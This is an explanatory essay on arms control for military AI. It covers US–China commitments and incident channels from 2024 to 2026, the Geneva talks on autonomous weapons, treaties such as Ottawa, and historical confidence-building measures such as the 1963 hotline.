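AI makes these gaps more serious. Someone could download a model trained in one country, run it in another and order supplies from a third. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check who is buying and whether the ordered sequence resembles that of a dangerous microbe, but most governments have left such checks voluntary. AI companies can refuse dangerous requests and watch for suspicious users, but they lose much of that control once they release a model's weights.

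Governments could require such safeguards without a new treaty. The biological convention already obliges each member to take "any necessary measures" to prevent anyone on its territory from developing these weapons. A member could reasonably read this as a duty to regulate the riskiest AI models and DNA sales, though no international body could force it to do so.

### AI as an inspector's assistant

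AI is already good at some of the routine work of verification. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and colleagues built a program that works out which events could have produced the seismic signals picked up by the test-ban treaty's sensor network. In their tests, it missed about 60% fewer events than the network's existing software. The IAEA has been trying similar methods on the many images from its cameras in nuclear plants. Such a program can find the few minutes of footage in which something moved, and an inspector can then judge them.

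Making a credible accusation against a government is harder than noticing suspicious activity. In 1992, laboratories could repeat the measurements that contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium. If an AI model flags a factory after combining thousands of trade records and satellite images, the accused government will ask how the model reached that conclusion and may say that someone forged the images. Inspectors would need evidence that other experts could check without trusting the model. Getting that evidence often requires a visit, which the government can refuse unless a treaty gives inspectors the right to make one.

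Better inspection of mobile missiles could even do harm. A treaty that limited China's missile trucks would be easier to check if AI could find and count them all from space. But an attacker could use the same program to target them. China would therefore have good reason to prefer occasional inspections that confirm the total without revealing every truck's current location.

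## What limits on military AI have states accepted?

No treaty yet limits military AI. Governments have issued statements, promised to warn each other about accidents, and agreed to keep discussing rules for autonomous weapons. The promises between the United States and China resemble the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which did not limit either side's weapons. Many governments want to ban some autonomous weapons, as blinding lasers were banned, but twelve years of talks have not produced a ban. No agreement on AI resembles the caps on missiles or the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are similar in purpose to nonproliferation, but China never agreed to them.

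### The hotline and the rules for sailors

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long letter from Khrushchev. He had his final answer read out on Moscow radio because diplomatic channels were too slow. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link. It used teleprinters instead of telephones, so that each leader could write in his own language and translators could work carefully.

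The hotline's first serious test came during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when Washington and Moscow exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked the American spy ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to explain that the aircraft leaving American carriers were going to help the ship, not to join the war. This prevented a possible misunderstanding, but the hotline also let leaders deliver threats faster. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action unless Israel stopped fighting, and Johnson sent the American fleet closer to Syria.

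The American and Soviet navies had meanwhile been harassing each other at sea. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of the other side's ships, signal their intentions, and stop aiming guns and missiles at them in mock attacks. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became rarer, but the agreement did not settle disputes about where ships could go. In 1988 two American warships entered Soviet waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of passage, and Soviet ships deliberately bumped them.

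The agreement worked because both navies wanted it and because a captain could see at once when the other side broke a rule. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous ships and aircraft. This seems practical, since an uncrewed ship that comes too close is as easy to see as a crewed one.

Emergency links between Washington and Beijing have a worse record. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American diplomats could not reach Chinese officials for hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials have long suspected that such safety measures would encourage American forces to operate closer to China.

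### What Washington and Beijing have said about AI

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government published the commitment in its own account of the meeting, but they signed nothing. The commitment covers only the final decision, not the warnings and advice behind it, and neither country can inspect the other's command system to confirm that it is being kept. They probably gave up little by making it, because neither was known to be planning to let a machine make that decision.

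When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. American officials had already proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, but the White House refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while China refers to an "AI Dialogue" and a channel "for AI incidents". The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence", so the dialogue is not about superintelligence in particular. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

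Neither announcement defines "incident". The term could cover a military drone that fires without orders, a stolen model, or an AI agent that breaks into a foreign hospital's computers, and different officials would have to handle each. Even with a good definition, a government might not report an accident that embarrassed it or revealed a secret system.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The Chinese account does not mention military decisions. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific agreement on the television channel CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions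 of it from the interview. In one version, the two sides agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and in the other, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Many warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a human would be too slow. Bessent's first version might forbid this, while the second would not. The second would also allow an officer to approve a thousand targets with one click, since a human would still be "involved". Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

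| Commitment | Where it appears | Binding in law? | What the other side can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use (2024) | Both governments' accounts | No | Almost nothing |
| AI dialogue (September 2026) | Both governments' statements | No | Whether officials meet |
| AI incident channel (September 2026) | Both governments' statements | No | Whether anyone answers, but not whether the other side reports every incident |
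| Humans in military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent's interview | No | Almost nothing |

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) argues that the September measures are not arms control, because they have no enforcement or verification and would not change the balance of AI power. Lonergan prefers to judge them by whether they make accidents less likely to escalate. By that standard, the incident channel is the most useful of the four, since even a rival that doubts an explanation may wait for more information before it retaliates. But the channel cannot slow the AI race. Trump rejected global AI regulation on the day of the Shenzhen meeting (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026), and his administration tightened the limits on China's access to chips that same week.

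### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Members address each type of weapon in a separate agreement, called a protocol, such as the one that bans blinding lasers. Each protocol binds only the states that join it. Members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new protocol.

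In 2023 states asked a group of government experts to work out the elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026. The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), summarises it. The experts' definition of an autonomous weapon excludes cases where the people planning an attack choose the specific target and the timing. Under the report, people remain responsible for what the weapons do, and states should limit where and for how long the weapons operate and what types of target they attack, keep them under responsible human command, and be able to switch them off where feasible.

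The International Committee of the Red Cross complained that this mostly restated the existing laws of war. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and also those whose behaviour nobody can predict. Many governments supported the second ban, but the report did not include it.

On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the convention's members to start negotiating. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. At the members' review conference in Geneva in November, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

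The United States wanted a non-binding document instead. It argued that governments could apply one without waiting for ratification and revise it as the technology changed. It also said that autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The first argument is reasonable for technical standards, which a treaty might freeze too early, but less convincing for a ban on unpredictable weapons, which would still make sense after the technology improved.

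China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 it said it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them as weapons that, among other things, nobody could switch off, and few armies would want such a weapon.

Russia did the most to obstruct the conference. It blocked the agenda on the first day, according to Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold, who favours a treaty, says its supporters made concessions through the last night. At about two in the morning they still proposed to "negotiate" an agreement with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases were gone, and the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

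| | What it would produce | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Proposal by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Main compromise proposal | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| What the conference adopted | A document whose legal force is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

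The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the conference's president, Julien Thöni, said the experts should now work out "which weapons can be forbidden according to international humanitarian law" and which ones states should only regulate. This is a small advance, because the experts will now write the document itself instead of a list of elements. They must also recommend whether it should be binding. But they too decide by consensus, so either Russia or the United States can block that recommendation in 2028.

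### A treaty without the unwilling powers

Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the convention, as others did with landmines. In 1996 the same convention produced only weak restrictions on landmines. Canada then invited governments that wanted a complete ban to sign one in Ottawa the following year, and 122 states did so in December 1997. States agreed to ban cluster munitions through a similar process in 2008, under rules that allowed a vote rather than giving each state a veto.

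Both treaties achieved a good deal. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosives left behind by war fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to under 3,500 in 2013, though later wars pushed the number up again. The treaties also affected some countries that did not join. The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions stopped making them in 2016, partly because political opposition had made them hard to sell.

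The drawback is that the most important states stay out. The United States, Russia and China joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty, so the United States broke no commitment of its own when it sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and landmines in 2024. Members may also leave when they feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty.

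A treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to sustain than the landmine treaty, because armies expect more from these weapons than they did from landmines. 日本時事新聞 makes this point about Japan, which would be bound by a treaty that left out China, Russia and North Korea. Poland or South Korea could raise the same objection. Outsiders would also find violations harder to prove, since a drone's wreckage may not show whether a person chose its target.

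A narrow treaty that banned only unpredictable weapons would suffer less from these problems. Commanders have little use for such weapons, so a state could give them up even if its neighbours did not. A ban on all autonomous weapons would probably attract mainly states that face no serious enemy. Neither treaty would do much to prevent a nuclear war that began with an AI error, because most of the nuclear-armed states would not join.

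### Resolutions and declarations

Governments have also made promises in larger groups. The General Assembly has passed several resolutions on military AI, which show what most states want but are not binding. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, and more than 50 states endorsed it. An early version included human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version did not. A series of international summits has produced similar principles. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not.

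These declarations can spread good habits, such as testing a system before using it and training officers not to trust it blindly. An army that adopts these habits reduces the risk of accidents even if its rivals do not. But the declarations give a government no reason to believe that its rivals have kept their word.

### Why governments wait

Lewis (2026) argues in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that people calling for an AI treaty ignore how governments behave. He says an agreement needs a small number of parties that see the same danger and agree that they must act on it. Soviet and American leaders feared the same thing because they remembered the Second World War and had lived through the Cuban missile crisis. China worries about AI as a weapon but seems to think it can manage the risk without slowing down, and Russia's views are unclear. Lewis would keep the talks out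 of the United Nations and would not let companies take part as equals. He also warns that China might negotiate mainly to hold back American companies.

Lewis wrote this in August 2026. A month later, China and the United States agreed to hold regular talks, so they were more willing to discuss AI than he expected, although they have not accepted any limits. The outcome in Geneva supports his preference for small groups. But his first condition may be too strict, because rivals can fear different things and still want the same rule. A Chinese official who worries about the party losing control and an American general who worries about a false alarm could both favour keeping AI out of nuclear command.

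Lewis also doubts that AI will lead to germ attacks, because biological weapons would remain difficult to use even if AI helped people design them. That difficulty may restrain armies more than small groups, and he overlooks the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

States usually wait before they govern a new technology. The political scientist Justin Canfil examined this habit in 2026. Waiting can be sensible because, early on, no government knows how useful a weapon will be or who will be best at making it. A government that acts early may give up something valuable or ban the wrong thing. A country that expects to lead has little reason to accept limits, and one that is behind does not want a treaty to keep it there. The American proposal for five more years of work on a non-binding text fits this pattern.

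But waiting can also make limits harder to agree on. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control before people understand its effects, and that by the time they do, too many depend on it. Wan and colleagues similarly argue that states should limit autonomous weapons before armies build their plans around them. Drones are already essential to both armies in Ukraine, so it may be too late to do this for some weapons. It is probably not too late for nuclear command, where armed forces change slowly.

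### From weak measures to strong ones

Weak measures have sometimes led to stronger ones. The 35 states that signed the Helsinki agreement in 1975 promised to announce military exercises of more than 25,000 troops three weeks ahead. Inviting foreign observers was optional. In Stockholm in 1986, the same states lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice to six weeks, and allowed each other short-notice inspections that the host could not refuse. The Soviet Union had never before agreed to inspections of its military activities on its territory, and it did so a year before the treaty on medium-range missiles.

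Gorbachev's rise to power explains much of this change, but by the time he wanted an agreement, diplomats had already spent a decade working on the rules. Without such a change, a weak measure can stay weak. For example, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began exchanging annual reports in 1987, but the convention still has no inspectors. A weak measure can even do harm if governments use it as an excuse to do nothing more.

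The AI incident channel could become useful fairly soon. Operators of the 1963 hotline tested it every hour, with Washington sending messages on even hours and Moscow on odd ones. The United States and China could agree on a list of incidents, name an office on each side that must answer at any hour, and practise with invented accidents. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and they could settle all this without either country revealing how its AI systems work.
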